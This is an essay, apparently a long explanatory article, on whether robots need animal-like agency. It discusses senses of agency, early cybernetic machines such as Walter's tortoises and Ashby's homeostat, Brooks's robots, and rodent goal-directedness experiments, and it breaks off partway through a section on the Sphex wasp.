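# Do robots need agency, and do animals have an agency that AI systems lack?

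## The claim that robots need agency, and the terms it uses

Agency, in the most general sense, is the capacity to act. A mouse that has found a way into a pantry has this capacity. It comes back for weeks, takes another route when someone blocks the hole, gives up on a sealed tin and goes for the flour, and stays away when it smells the cat, all without being told to. A household robot that clears a table also acts when it finds the plates, grips them and carries them to the sink. But it starts because a person told it to clear the table, and once the table is bare it stands still until someone gives it another instruction.

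Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think that this difference matters for engineering. Robots, they argue, will not cope with ordinary homes and laboratories until they have something of what the mouse has. Spelled out, the claim runs in four steps:

1. Animals pursue goals of their own, meaning goals that arise from an animal's needs or organisation.
2. Current AI products pursue only assigned goals, meaning goals that a designer, trainer or user gives them.
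3. Acting in an open physical world, where nobody can list the objects and events beforehand, takes what animals have.
4. So robots will need agency, and engineers could add it on the model of animals.

### The claim as neuroscientists put it

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay on a neuroscience news site that was online by the end of March 2025, gives a clear, short version of the claim. (NeuroAI is research that applies ideas from neuroscience to AI and the reverse.) The essay defines agency as "the ability to autonomously pursue goals over extended periods" and finds it in every animal, from a worm following a chemical gradient to a mouse in a pantry. Its main argument is an analogy with vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the mammalian brain that respond to edges, and others that combine these signals over a wider area.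 Computer scientists then wrote separate programs for edges, shading and motion, hoping to assemble them into a machine that sees. For decades the results failed whenever the lighting changed or one object partly hid another. The essay predicts that building agency from separate modules for perception, planning and action will disappoint in the same way. An animal has competing objectives, such as food and safety, and neuroscientists do not yet know how these combine into coherent behaviour over long periods.

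The analogy can also be used against the essay's argument. Machine vision did eventually work, as the essay grants, and whether anyone understood vision much better by then is still debated. If agency goes the same way, engineers may get it without first learning how mice do it. Another article in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series made roughly that point, noting that many recent advances in AI owe little to neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the networks that made machine vision work back through Yann LeCun and Kunihiko Fukushima to what Hubel and Wiesel saw. Both accounts can be right, because engineers needed only to borrow loosely from the brain, not to explain it fully.

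The essay's remarks about AI agents are now more out of date than its argument. It expressed doubt that agents built on language models would manage to read the literature, form a hypothesis, test it and analyse the data, and said that nobody could yet trust one to submit a grant proposal through the website of the US National Institutes of Health. By July 2026, Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, counted analysing data and proposing hypotheses among the work that AI agents had begun to take on. Zador and colleagues, who criticise the current approach, grant that language models write and debug working code. Software that does this can very probably submit a proposal through a website, though whether a university should let it do so unsupervised is a separate question.

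The essay's claims about physical tasks have held up better. It said that no autonomous AI system could clean a house or run a laboratory. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* likewise reports that AI gets through the literature in an afternoon, while robots struggle with a pipette. Zador and colleagues write that AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes". A robot that reliably cleared tables would refute this claim about skill, but it would not show whose goals the robot pursues.

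### What the machines consist of

Embodiment means that a system senses and acts through a physical or simulated body. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) also counts on-screen characters as embodied, partly because a visible form makes users trust a system more, but the argument about robots concerns bodies that push and lift things. Embodiment is distinct from agency. By that paper's definition, a robot that repeats a fixed program is not an agent, even though it has a body. Software that books flights may be an agent without having one.

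A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The table-clearing robot's policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands many times a second. Engineers once wrote such rules by hand, but now the rule is often a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. A policy is written π(a | o), the probability that the system takes action a when it observes o.

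Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy. The system tries actions, a program scores the results with a number (the reward), and a training procedure adjusts the network so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Chai and Railton use AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to show how far this method can go without human games to copy. AlphaZero found moves that nobody had shown it, but its designers had assigned its goal by choosing to reward winning.

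A large language model is a network that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Companies then train it further to follow instructions. On product pages, an "AI agent" is such a model running in a loop with tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a request, opens files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that "agentic" is a technical label in this context and that philosophers mean something else by agency. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes further, saying that many things called agents resemble humans in their behaviour but do not have agency.

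### How each step could fail while the others stand

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a good explanation in terms of desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which are simpler mechanisms that need no inner picture of a goal. If that were true of the pantry mouse, the mouse would be less purposeful than it looks, and the statement about animals would need at least a rewrite. The robot's owner would still set its task, and the kitchen would be no easier for the robot.

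*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives the firmest defense of the statement about AI products. It argues that AI systems get their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, and that ChatGPT's answers vary because developers built in a random element. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the operator modifies it, as one does with a tool. The argument from determinism is weak, since by the same reasoning a mouse in a deterministic universe would have no agency. The argument about purposes is better, but a system's purposes can come from outside to different degrees. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, but the car works out when to brake and which lane to take. Chai and Railton accept that people "mostly" specify the goals of today's systems but add that the idea of agency doesn't require this. Aran Nayebi, who works on both neuroscience and AI, went further and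 told The Transmitter (2025) that AI differs from earlier technology because it "intentionally produces actions". Training might also leave a system with a goal that nobody chose. Experiments would have to test this, and finding such a goal wouldn't change the facts about mice.

The argument depends mostly on the step about the open physical world, which Zador and colleagues argue for most fully. Physical action requires continuous control in real time, based on noisy and partial measurements. Errors cause real damage, and there is no way to start over. Animals manage because their bodies and nervous systems evolved together. A fly's visual system, for example, is suited to how the scene moves past it when it flies in its own particular way, and a human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Animals also learn by predicting the effects of their own movements. Most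 robots, by contrast, are rigid, and separate teams develop their bodies and control software.

All of this may be true, but it is about skill. A robot could have soft fingers, dense touch sensors and an excellent model of what happens when it pushes a glass, and still start a task only when somebody tells it to. The phrase "what animals have" covers both the mouse's dexterity and its own reasons for being in the pantry, and evidence that robots need the dexterity doesn't show that they need reasons of their own. Nayebi (2026) uses a similarly broad phrase in *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, where he says that current AI lacks "embodied agency & interaction".

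Two arguments concern goals in particular. Chai and Railton observe that natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans, and that the more of an agent's responses are hardwired, the worse it adapts to changed circumstances. An essay in Big Think holds that a system learns what causes what only by intervening in the world, so general intelligence may require exercising agency. Neither argument fully shows that a robot needs goals of its own. Few owners want a kitchen robot that reconsiders whether clearing tables is worthwhile, and a person can assign a robot the goal of finding out what happens when it pushes things.

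The conclusion carries a further risk, because robots might need goals of their own while the animal model proves a poor guide to building them. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued for investing in that model, with an "embodied Turing test" that would compare artificial animals with living ones. Conversely, engineers might succeed in giving drives to a robot that works well without them.

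### Three senses of agency

Part of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. Researchers who took the term from computer science mostly use it in a minimal sense. According to *Active Inference* (2026), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered a weak and a strong definition of AI agency around the turn of the century, and the field kept the weak one, which focuses on autonomy and goal-directedness. The paper argues that these two properties are not enough for everything people want to use the concept for.

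In the functional sense, a system has agency when it adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it maps a room, checks for dust and switches itself on. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton break it into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and doing all of this without outside control. A sponge larva, which has only the forerunner of a nervous system, scores low on these capacities, as does the vacuum cleaner, but neither scores zero. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the threshold for agency higher on this scale and excludes the thermostat, on the ground that it merely reacts.

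Having agency in the intentional sense means acting on beliefs and desires. For example, a woman walks to the cupboard because she wants coffee and believes it is there. This is the standard philosophical account of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she knew nothing about. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. It counts as her action because it is intentional under at least one description. Acting intentionally goes with acting for a reason, and on Davidson's early view the reason consists of a desire and a matching belief.

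The standard theory adds that these mental states must cause the movement, and must cause it in the right way. Davidson illustrates the second condition with a climber who intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but he has not acted. Philosophers have found it hard to say in general what separates such cases from real actions. Many also now treat intentions as distinct mental states that hold a plan together over time, rather than as combinations of belief and desire.

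Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler creatures. The self-maintaining sense of agency starts from simple organisms instead. In this sense, a system has agency when it acts to keep itself in existence, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues developed a definition of this kind in 2009, on which even very simple organisms have one goal of their own, to go on existing.

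| | Functional | Intentional | Self-maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: one measurement, one response | No, on most accounts | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, in a narrow range | No, on most accounts | Yes |
| Rat | Yes, across many situations | Disputed | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes, within its task | Disputed | No |

The disputed cells depend on what it takes to have a belief. For Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. This criterion includes both the rat and the coding agent, but not a thermostat, whose behavior a wiring diagram predicts just as well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses this criterion to argue that the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really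 represent the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "far from obvious" whether artificial systems have them. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. His test excludes the rat but may admit a coding agent, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use the intentional sense to separate animals from machines.

Only the self-maintaining column clearly separates the rat from the coding agent. In that sense, it is fair to say that current AI products lack what animals have, and *Transforming Agency* (2024) likewise denies that language models are autonomous agents. In the functional sense, the claim is false, or true only as a matter of degree. It is almost trivially true that a table-clearing robot needs functional agency, because a plate will slip and the robot must tighten its grip. It is a much bolder claim that the robot needs to care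 about its own survival to hold a plate. An argument that shows AI lacks self-maintaining agency and robots need functional agency uses the word in two senses, so it doesn't show that robots need what AI lacks.

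## Simple machines that behaved like animals, 1948 to 1991

A machine with very few parts can reproduce a surprising amount of what makes the pantry mouse look purposeful. William Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol known for his work on brain waves, built two such machines between 1948 and 1949, according to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. A working model of the brain's ten billion cells would have been too large and expensive, so Walter asked whether complex behaviour might depend less on the number of cells than on the connections between them. He worked out that even two cells could influence each other in ways that produced seven patterns of behaviour, including one in which nothing happens.

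### How the tortoises worked

Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reconstructs the tortoise's mechanism from Walter's unpublished notes. A tortoise had two sensors: a photoelectric cell, and a switch that closed when something pushed the shell or a slope tilted it. Two vacuum tubes in series amplified the photocell's signal. Each tube worked a relay, which sent current either to the driving motor or to the steering motor. Both motors acted on a single front wheel. The photocell sat on the same spindle as this wheel, so it always pointed where the wheel was heading.

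| What the sensors register | Driving motor | Steering motor | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | The tortoise wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | It hurries towards the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | It veers away |
| Pressure on the shell | Switches about once a second | Switches about once a second | It butts, turns and recoils until it is clear |

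The tortoise responded differently to moderate and bright light because its circuit amplified the signal in two stages. A moderate signal could work a relay only after both tubes had amplified it. A bright light worked the other relay after one tube, and this started the steering motor again. The tortoise approached the lamp clumsily. Its wheel locked at whatever angle it had when the light struck the photocell, so the tortoise usually drifted off course, lost the light and had to swing the wheel nearly all the way round to find it again. Each correction left it pointing more directly at the lamp.

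Walter used a defect in the circuit to make the tortoises recharge themselves. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less. A lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise therefore didn't repel one with a low battery, and the tortoise kept going until it reached the lamp. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch. A tortoise entered when its battery was low, the charger held it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp drove it out, although no part of the circuit represented hunger or the hutch.

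It is doubtful that the tortoises ever completed a full recharging cycle. IEEE Spectrum presents their return to the hutch as fact, but Holland found no record of a complete cycle. In a BBC newsreel, Elsie heads straight for the hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled her steering. Walter admitted that most of his creatures, if left alone, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement. There is good photographic evidence that the tortoises found their way into the lighted hutch, but much less evidence that their need for power determined when they went in.

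### What observers took for purpose

One newspaper promised toys that "feed themselves, sleep, think, walk". Walter encouraged such claims. He started a tortoise at the same distance from two equal lights, and when it visited one and then the other, he called this free will, by which he meant unpredictability. In a medieval puzzle, an ass starves between two equal piles of hay. The tortoise did not get stuck between the lights because its rotating photocell detected one before the other.

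Walter also claimed that the tortoises showed a form of self-recognition. The headlamp shone only while the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the reflected light stopped the motor, which put out the headlamp and removed the reflection, so the motor started again. As this repeated, the tortoise flickered and jigged. If an animal did this, Walter wrote, a biologist "would be justified in attributing to it a capacity for self-recognition". The surviving photograph gives his claim little support, because the tortoise in it carries a candle to trace its path, and the candle's reflection was far brighter than the headlamp's. Holland thinks the picture more likely shows a tortoise repeatedly approaching a light and bumping into the glass.

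Sterelny's worry that simple drives might explain what we attribute to desires certainly applies to the tortoises, because we have their wiring diagram. Dennett's criterion gives a less clear result. A visitor who saw them at the 1951 Festival of Britain might have predicted their movements quite well by assuming that they wanted light, but Walter didn't need that assumption to predict them.

The tortoises also show that acting without instructions does not prove a system has its own goals rather than assigned ones. In his notes, Walter contrasted them with a typewriter or a computer, which "waits for a human being to operate it". A tortoise began exploring as soon as someone switched it on, and nobody told it where to go. In that respect it was more like the mouse than the robot that stands still beside a bare table. But Walter had chosen everything that attracted or repelled it.

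### A machine that rewired itself until it was stable

The tortoises' responses were fixed. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist in Gloucester, wanted to explain how responses improve. He and Walter both belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club for British scientists interested in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it with a paw or stalk it. Later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little.

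Ashby saw why it would be hard to build such a system part by part. A tongue movement that is harmful while the teeth are closing is useful while they open, so no movement is right or wrong in itself. Likewise, whether a nerve cell's activity is correct depends on what other cells are doing. An engineer therefore can't specify the correct behaviour of each part in advance. Ashby instead left the details to chance and let the machine as a whole discard the combinations that failed.

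His homeostat, a machine of the 1940s, had four units, each with a magnet that could swing away from its central position. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives the equation of motion for one of them:

ẍᵢ = h Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

Here xᵢ is the distance of magnet i from its centre, and aᵢₖ is the strength and direction of unit k's influence on it. The last term works like friction, and h and j are constants. If a single unit acts only on itself and both constants equal 1, the magnet settles back to the centre after a push when a is −1, but even the slightest push sends it further and further out when a is +1. With four coupled units, whether the magnets settle depends on all the values of a together.

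The machine then worked as follows:

1. The experimenter pushes a magnet or changes a connection, and the disturbance spreads through the units.
2. If the current settings are stable, all four magnets swing back and nothing else happens.
3. If a magnet swings past a critical angle of about 45°, a relay closes. At regular intervals, a stepping switch in that unit now moves to its next position, which gives the unit a new setting that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers.
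4. The magnets respond to the new setting. If one of them still goes out of bounds, its switch steps again. Once all are back within bounds, the stepping stops.

Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together allowed 390,625 combinations, according to Strix Research's summary of Ashby's account. Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes disturbances that the machine can absorb with its existing settings from those that force it to reorganise. He says that when the machine reorganises and becomes stable again, it "has learned".

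The homeostat reached stability by changing its settings at random while something was out of bounds and stopping when nothing was. It did not compare one setting with another, and no setting brought it closer to a good one. Ashby compared this to natural selection, where successful forms replace unsuccessful ones although no organism aims at the result. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* says that one may interpret the values the machine preserves as a goal. That seems fair if "goal" describes where the machine stops. If goal-directedness means producing the same outcome when circumstances change, the homeostat does better than the tortoise, since an experimenter could reverse a connection and the machine would usually find another way to become stable.

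A system can settle into a state without seeking it, as a marble does in a bowl. Ashby came close to equating the two when he wrote that all isolated systems whose present state determines the next one go towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander indefinitely. Unlike the marble, the homeostat has a second loop, which changes the machine's own rules of response when the existing rules fail.

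Ashby set the homeostat's bounds. He imagined a version that could move about and whose bounds would make it look for brightly lit places, something like a tortoise that learned. Later learning agents that regulate internal needs raise the same question of who sets the bounds.

Random search also gets slow. Battle simulated the device in a robot in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* and found that adding units lengthened the time it took to adapt. If each unit has an even chance of landing on a good setting, and all must do so at once, four units need 16 attempts on average and twenty need about a million. A kitten learning to behave near a fire, or a household robot learning to handle a wine glass, could not make that many attempts.

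### Brooks's robots and the missing goal

Most AI researchers of the following decades built machines that searched an internal description of the world for a plan and then carried out the plan. According to The New York Times, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) noticed in the 1980s that insects were far more capable than his robots despite having little brainpower. His subsumption architecture, published in 1986, replaces the central description with layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The bottom layer might keep the robot from hitting things, the next might make it wander, and one above that might make it head for distant places. An engineer gets each layer working before adding another. The lower layers keep running, but a higher layer can override some of their signals.

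The layers consist of small units that each read perhaps ten or twenty bits of information. The wiring determines in advance which unit wins when two conflict, so no part of the robot looks over the options and picks one. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, sums up the idea as trading representation for control. If the robot needs to know where the wall is, for example, it measures the distance again instead of consulting a map.

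Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Some of its layers steered it along walls and around furniture. When its laser detected a shape like a can, another layer turned the body until the arm was in front of the can, and the wheels stopped. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to feel its way forward once they had stopped turning, without any message from the can finder. When sensors in the hand detected something between the fingers, the fingers closed, which started the trip back. Kirsh describes a can collector that works on the same principle. Its hand takes over when the camera image stops moving and a streak of red appears.

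No component of Herbert contained the statement "collect cans" or checked whether the job was going well, though an observer would say the robot was looking for cans. If someone placed a can between its fingers, it would close them and set off as if it had found the can itself. It would also have kept collecting cans after its owner stopped wanting them.

Brooks set out the general argument in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowed "partial models of the world". People often think he banned every kind of internal model, and a later historical study, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his protest.

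Herbert counts against the claim that robots need agency. It had a body and did a recognisable chore in rooms that nobody had tidied for it, yet it had no desire for cans on any account that requires an internal state to represent what is desired. So a robot can have a body and do something useful with it without having agency in the intentional sense. Someone who follows Dennett could still call Herbert an agent, but on that view a robot is an agent because its behaviour is predictable in a certain way, and an engineer has nothing extra to install. Herbert still had an assigned goal, which its designers had put into the wiring instead of writing it down, so a system can have an assigned goal without representing it.

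### What Kirsh thought such robots could not do

Brooks held that the same approach could be extended very far. Kirsh's paper opens by asking whether 97% of human activity runs without concepts, on mechanisms that people share with insects, and Brooks's answer was close to yes. Kirsh agreed that much of it does, including walking, juggling and tying shoelaces. He also included jigsaw puzzles, at least those whose pieces cannot be fitted together wrongly, because the difficulty lies in seeing what fits and the player need not think ahead.

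Kirsh's objection concerned what a creature gains from having concepts. To have the concept "red" in his sense, a creature must be able to recognise what red things have in common, understand that other things could be red too, and combine "red" with other concepts to consider situations that do not exist. A creature with concepts can also recognise an object as the same one it met yesterday. Kirsh wrote that chimpanzees have such capacities, praying mantises lack them, and human newborns mostly lack them.

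Many ordinary activities seem to depend on this. Kirsh listed taking advice, leaving oneself reminders, preparing for something, drawing analogies and imagining how an action would turn out. Suppose Herbert's owner wants it to leave the cans in the meeting room until the visitors have gone. Herbert can't sense a departure that hasn't happened yet, and the cans it should leave look exactly like the ones it should take. An engineer could add a layer for meeting rooms, but a different kind of request would need another layer. Some robots now accept written instructions, but they get this ability from networks trained on language rather than from another layer of reflexes.

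Brooks could answer that such cases are rare, or that thinking is too slow to guide movement. Kirsh had a good reply to the point about speed. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, and nobody doubts that concepts play a part in the choice. His case is weaker on how much of life needs concepts, because he had no measurement to support his view, just as Brooks had none to support the 97%. Kirsh also conceded that the word "representation" is slippery. The signals on the wires in Brooks's robots varied with edges and other features of the room, and if that is enough for representation, the robots had plenty of it. Kirsh therefore preferred to argue about concepts.

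His argument is more about the robot's skill than about where its goals come from. A robot that understood the request about the meeting room would need to represent a goal and a condition on it. That would bring it somewhat closer to agency in the intentional sense, though the goal would still be its owner's.

### Did early animals have goals, or just coordinated bodies?

Brooks and Kirsh both treated insects as the simple end of the scale. Keijzer (2006) argues in *Differentiating Animality from Agency Towards a Foundation for Cognition* that simple animals look simple only because people describe them as agents. His example is *Aglantha digitale*, a small transparent jellyfish. It swims slowly to feed and fast to escape when touched. Its tentacles catch plankton and bring it to the edge of the bell, where the mouth bends over to swallow it. A list of the jellyfish's decisions would be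 hardly longer than a list of the tortoise's.

Swimming takes remarkable coordination, because the jellyfish has to contract muscles across its whole bell in the right pattern, and the bell is gigantic compared with the cells that do the work. Keijzer compares this to building an arch out of three stones. The task is trivial with bricks but a feat with megaliths weighing tons, even though the same description, "put one stone across two others", fits both. Walter never faced this problem because he bought motors, which turn a wheel as soon as current flows.

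Keijzer calls this bodily organisation "animality", meaning the way an animal senses and moves to change its surroundings in the service of its metabolism and reproduction. He prefers it to agency as a starting point for a theory of cognition because he analyses agency as something observers ascribe. They can ascribe it even to a thermostat, and it is hard to see how a system could acquire it by degrees. Animality is a property of the body itself and comes in degrees, which he traces from free-swimming bacteria up to humans.

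If he is right, the earliest animals may not have needed goals except in the sense of maintaining themselves, but they did need a way to make many cells move as one body in response to touch. The evidence is indirect, since *Aglantha* is a living species and not an ancestor. Keijzer also took the word from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that animal life involves emotion as well as movement and perception. Jonas argued that an animal going after distant food needs "continuous emotional intent" to bridge the gap between setting out and arriving. Keijzer's definition includes movement and perception but does not clearly include this intent.

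His reason for excluding robots is weak. He compares them to computer simulations of life, which are lifelike but not alive. Yet his first example of layering, one of the three concepts he uses to analyse animality, is Brooks's robots. A soft robot that swam by sending waves of contraction through its body would have much of what he admires in the jellyfish, and it would fail his definition mainly because it has no metabolism. Lacking a metabolism might matter a great deal for whether the robot has a mind, but it is much less clear why it would matter for whether the robot can clear a table.

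The jellyfish supports Zador and colleagues' advice that engineers design the body and its control together, but it is no comparable reason to give a robot goals of its own. The mouse may be different, because goals had ample time to evolve in the more than half a billion years that separate it from the first animals.

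## How experiments show that animals act for goals, 1981 to the present

Suppose the pantry mouse returns every night to the shelf where it once found flour. It may want flour and expect to find it there. Or the sight of the shelf may simply set it running that way because doing so has so often led to food, in which case it would keep coming even after flour had begun to disgust it. Watching the mouse won't show which explanation is right, and nobody has a wiring diagram of a mouse as Walter had of his tortoises. But an experimenter can make flour less appealing to the mouse, leave the pantry unchanged, and see whether the visits stop.

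In 1990 the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson set out what experiments must show to establish that an animal acts for a goal. *GOALIATH*, a theoretical paper on goal-directed behaviour, summarises their proposal as two criteria. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome. The desire criterion requires it to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome. These are the belief and desire of the standard philosophical account of action, in a form that experimenters can test in rats.

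In a later exchange in *Mind & Language*, Heyes and Dickinson stressed the criteria's practical value rather than their logical force. The experiments can make rival explanations harder to believe, but they can't prove that an animal acts for a goal. As with any scientific hypothesis, a sceptic can always keep a rival explanation by changing some background assumption.

### Outcome devaluation

The first of these experiments was older than the criteria. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported work with hungry rats at Cambridge. The procedure, now known as outcome devaluation, has three stages:

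1. The rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. With no lever to press, they eat the pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them nauseous. After several rounds they eat fewer pellets. Control rats get pellets and injections too, but at separate times, so they have no cause to connect them.
3. All the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

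The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the controls.

The lever must deliver no pellets in the last stage, because otherwise the rat would taste the disgusting food after pressing and learn to press less by ordinary trial and error. Without pellets, the rat has never pressed the lever and then received food it dislikes. To press less, it must combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad.

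A little notation makes the difference plain. In the simplest kind of habit, a single number s stands for the strength of the tendency to press. It changes only after a press:

s ← s + α(r − s)

Here r is the reward that the press has just brought and α is the speed of learning. An illness that strikes away from the lever leaves s untouched, so a rat that ran on this number alone would start the test pressing as eagerly as before. A rat that looks ahead to the outcome works out something else:

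V(press) = P(pellet | press) × u(pellet)

The first factor is the chance that a press brings a pellet, and u is what a pellet is worth to the rat at that moment. Illness lowers u, so V falls before the rat touches the lever again. During the test, s also falls in both groups because no press earns anything. The evidence is therefore the difference between the groups, particularly at the start of the test.

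A simple drive might still explain the result if illness takes away a rat's appetite. The unpaired injections already count against this, and later designs test it more directly. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical one, in which a rat presses a lever for food pellets and pulls a chain for sucrose solution. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of one reward and then watches what it does. A general loss of hunger would reduce both actions. If the rat presses the lever less after a meal of pellets but pulls the chain as before, something in it must register which food the lever brings.

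*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) tested mice that had each worked for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Each mouse could drink that flavour for 45 minutes before one test, and a different flavour for 45 minutes before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one. They had drunk about the same amount both times, so a full stomach doesn't explain the difference.

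### Contingency degradation

A rat can be sensitive to the value of food without knowing that pressing the lever produces it. It might approach the lever because it associates the lever with food, as it might approach a bowl. The companion test, contingency degradation, breaks the causal link between the press and the food but leaves the food's value unchanged.

One can express the strength of that link as the difference between two probabilities:

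ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a pellet arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, ΔP, the probability of food with a press minus the probability without one, is 0.10. If the experimenter also drops free pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although a press is still just as likely to be followed by food. A mechanism that only strengthened whatever came just before food would keep strengthening the press. But rats press less, which suggests that they track whether pressing makes a difference.

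Free food may also reduce lever pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it at the food cup. Experimenters control for this by giving the animal two actions and degrading the link between action and reward for only one. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports both devaluation and degradation tests on the same rats, which had learned to press a lever and push a tilting device. The rats first chose between the two actions after selective devaluation. They then trained again, went through selective degradation, and chose again. This design gives separate evidence for each criterion from the same animal. Most claims about simpler creatures lack comparable evidence.

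### How an action becomes a habit, and when it doesn't

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect depends on how long a rat has trained. *Investigating habits* describes how rats that had trained little beyond learning the task pressed less once the food had made them ill. After much longer training, rats kept pressing for the pellets even though they had learned to dislike them.

In both cases, an observer would have seen a hungry rat pressing a lever. So goal-directedness belongs to a particular action at a particular stage of practice, not to a species as a whole. The pantry mouse may have gone to the shelf for flour in the first week and out of habit by the sixth. Many researchers explain the change with two brain systems, one that evaluates outcomes and another that links situations directly to responses. Damage to different parts of a rodent's brain does impair them separately.

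People have habits, but it is surprisingly hard to create them in experiments through long practice. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five attempts made between 2011 and 2016, all of which failed. In one, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to cancel unpleasant shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left or right of the screen signalled a shock to the wrist on that side. One group practised responding to each signal twice, and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and showed the rectangles again without giving any shocks. The students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

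Thirty-three presses are far fewer than the number of times a person has tied a shoelace, so this experiment alone proves little. But de Wit and colleagues also tried twice to reproduce the one published success in humans, and failed both times. In that study, 31 people worked for snacks, and those who trained for three days adjusted less than those who trained for one. The same problem occurs in other animals. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training, and cites a classic experiment on rats that had learned two actions for two different foods.

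Dickinson has suggested why a second action might matter. A rat that presses a single lever at a high, constant rate almost never finds out what happens when it doesn't press. It therefore loses its evidence about the second term of ΔP, and with it the reason to treat pressing as the cause of the food. An animal that keeps switching between two actions continues to collect that evidence. This would explain why habits form in monotonous tasks but not in varied ones, though it does not by itself explain why people failed to form habits in the tasks de Wit and colleagues gave them.

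An animal or person may fail a devaluation test because of a strong habit or because they are poor at weighing outcomes. De Wit and colleagues think their results fit the second explanation for why people with compulsive disorders did badly in earlier studies. Passing the test is more informative, because a fixed response cannot adjust to an illness that occurred somewhere else.

### The digger wasp that did not always repeat itself

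For decades, philosophers and computer scientists took the digger wasp *Sphex* as proof that insects only look purposeful. The wasp stings a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the usual telling, the wasp repeated this forty times and would never have stopped. Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour.

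Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, followed the anecdote back to its origin. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did report forty repetitions in 1879. In the same passage he reported another colony whose wasps saw through the trick after two or three attempts. A popular science book of 1931 retold Fabre's forty repetitions together with a contrary result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. The engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from that book in 1963, and he left the contrary result out. Cognitive scientists then copied Wooldridge. The results that Keijzer collected look like this:

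| Who moved the prey | Wasp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Some colonies never varied, one wasp through 40 trials; another colony broke the routine after a few |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | An American *Sphex* | One wasp broke the routine after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions, then a change |
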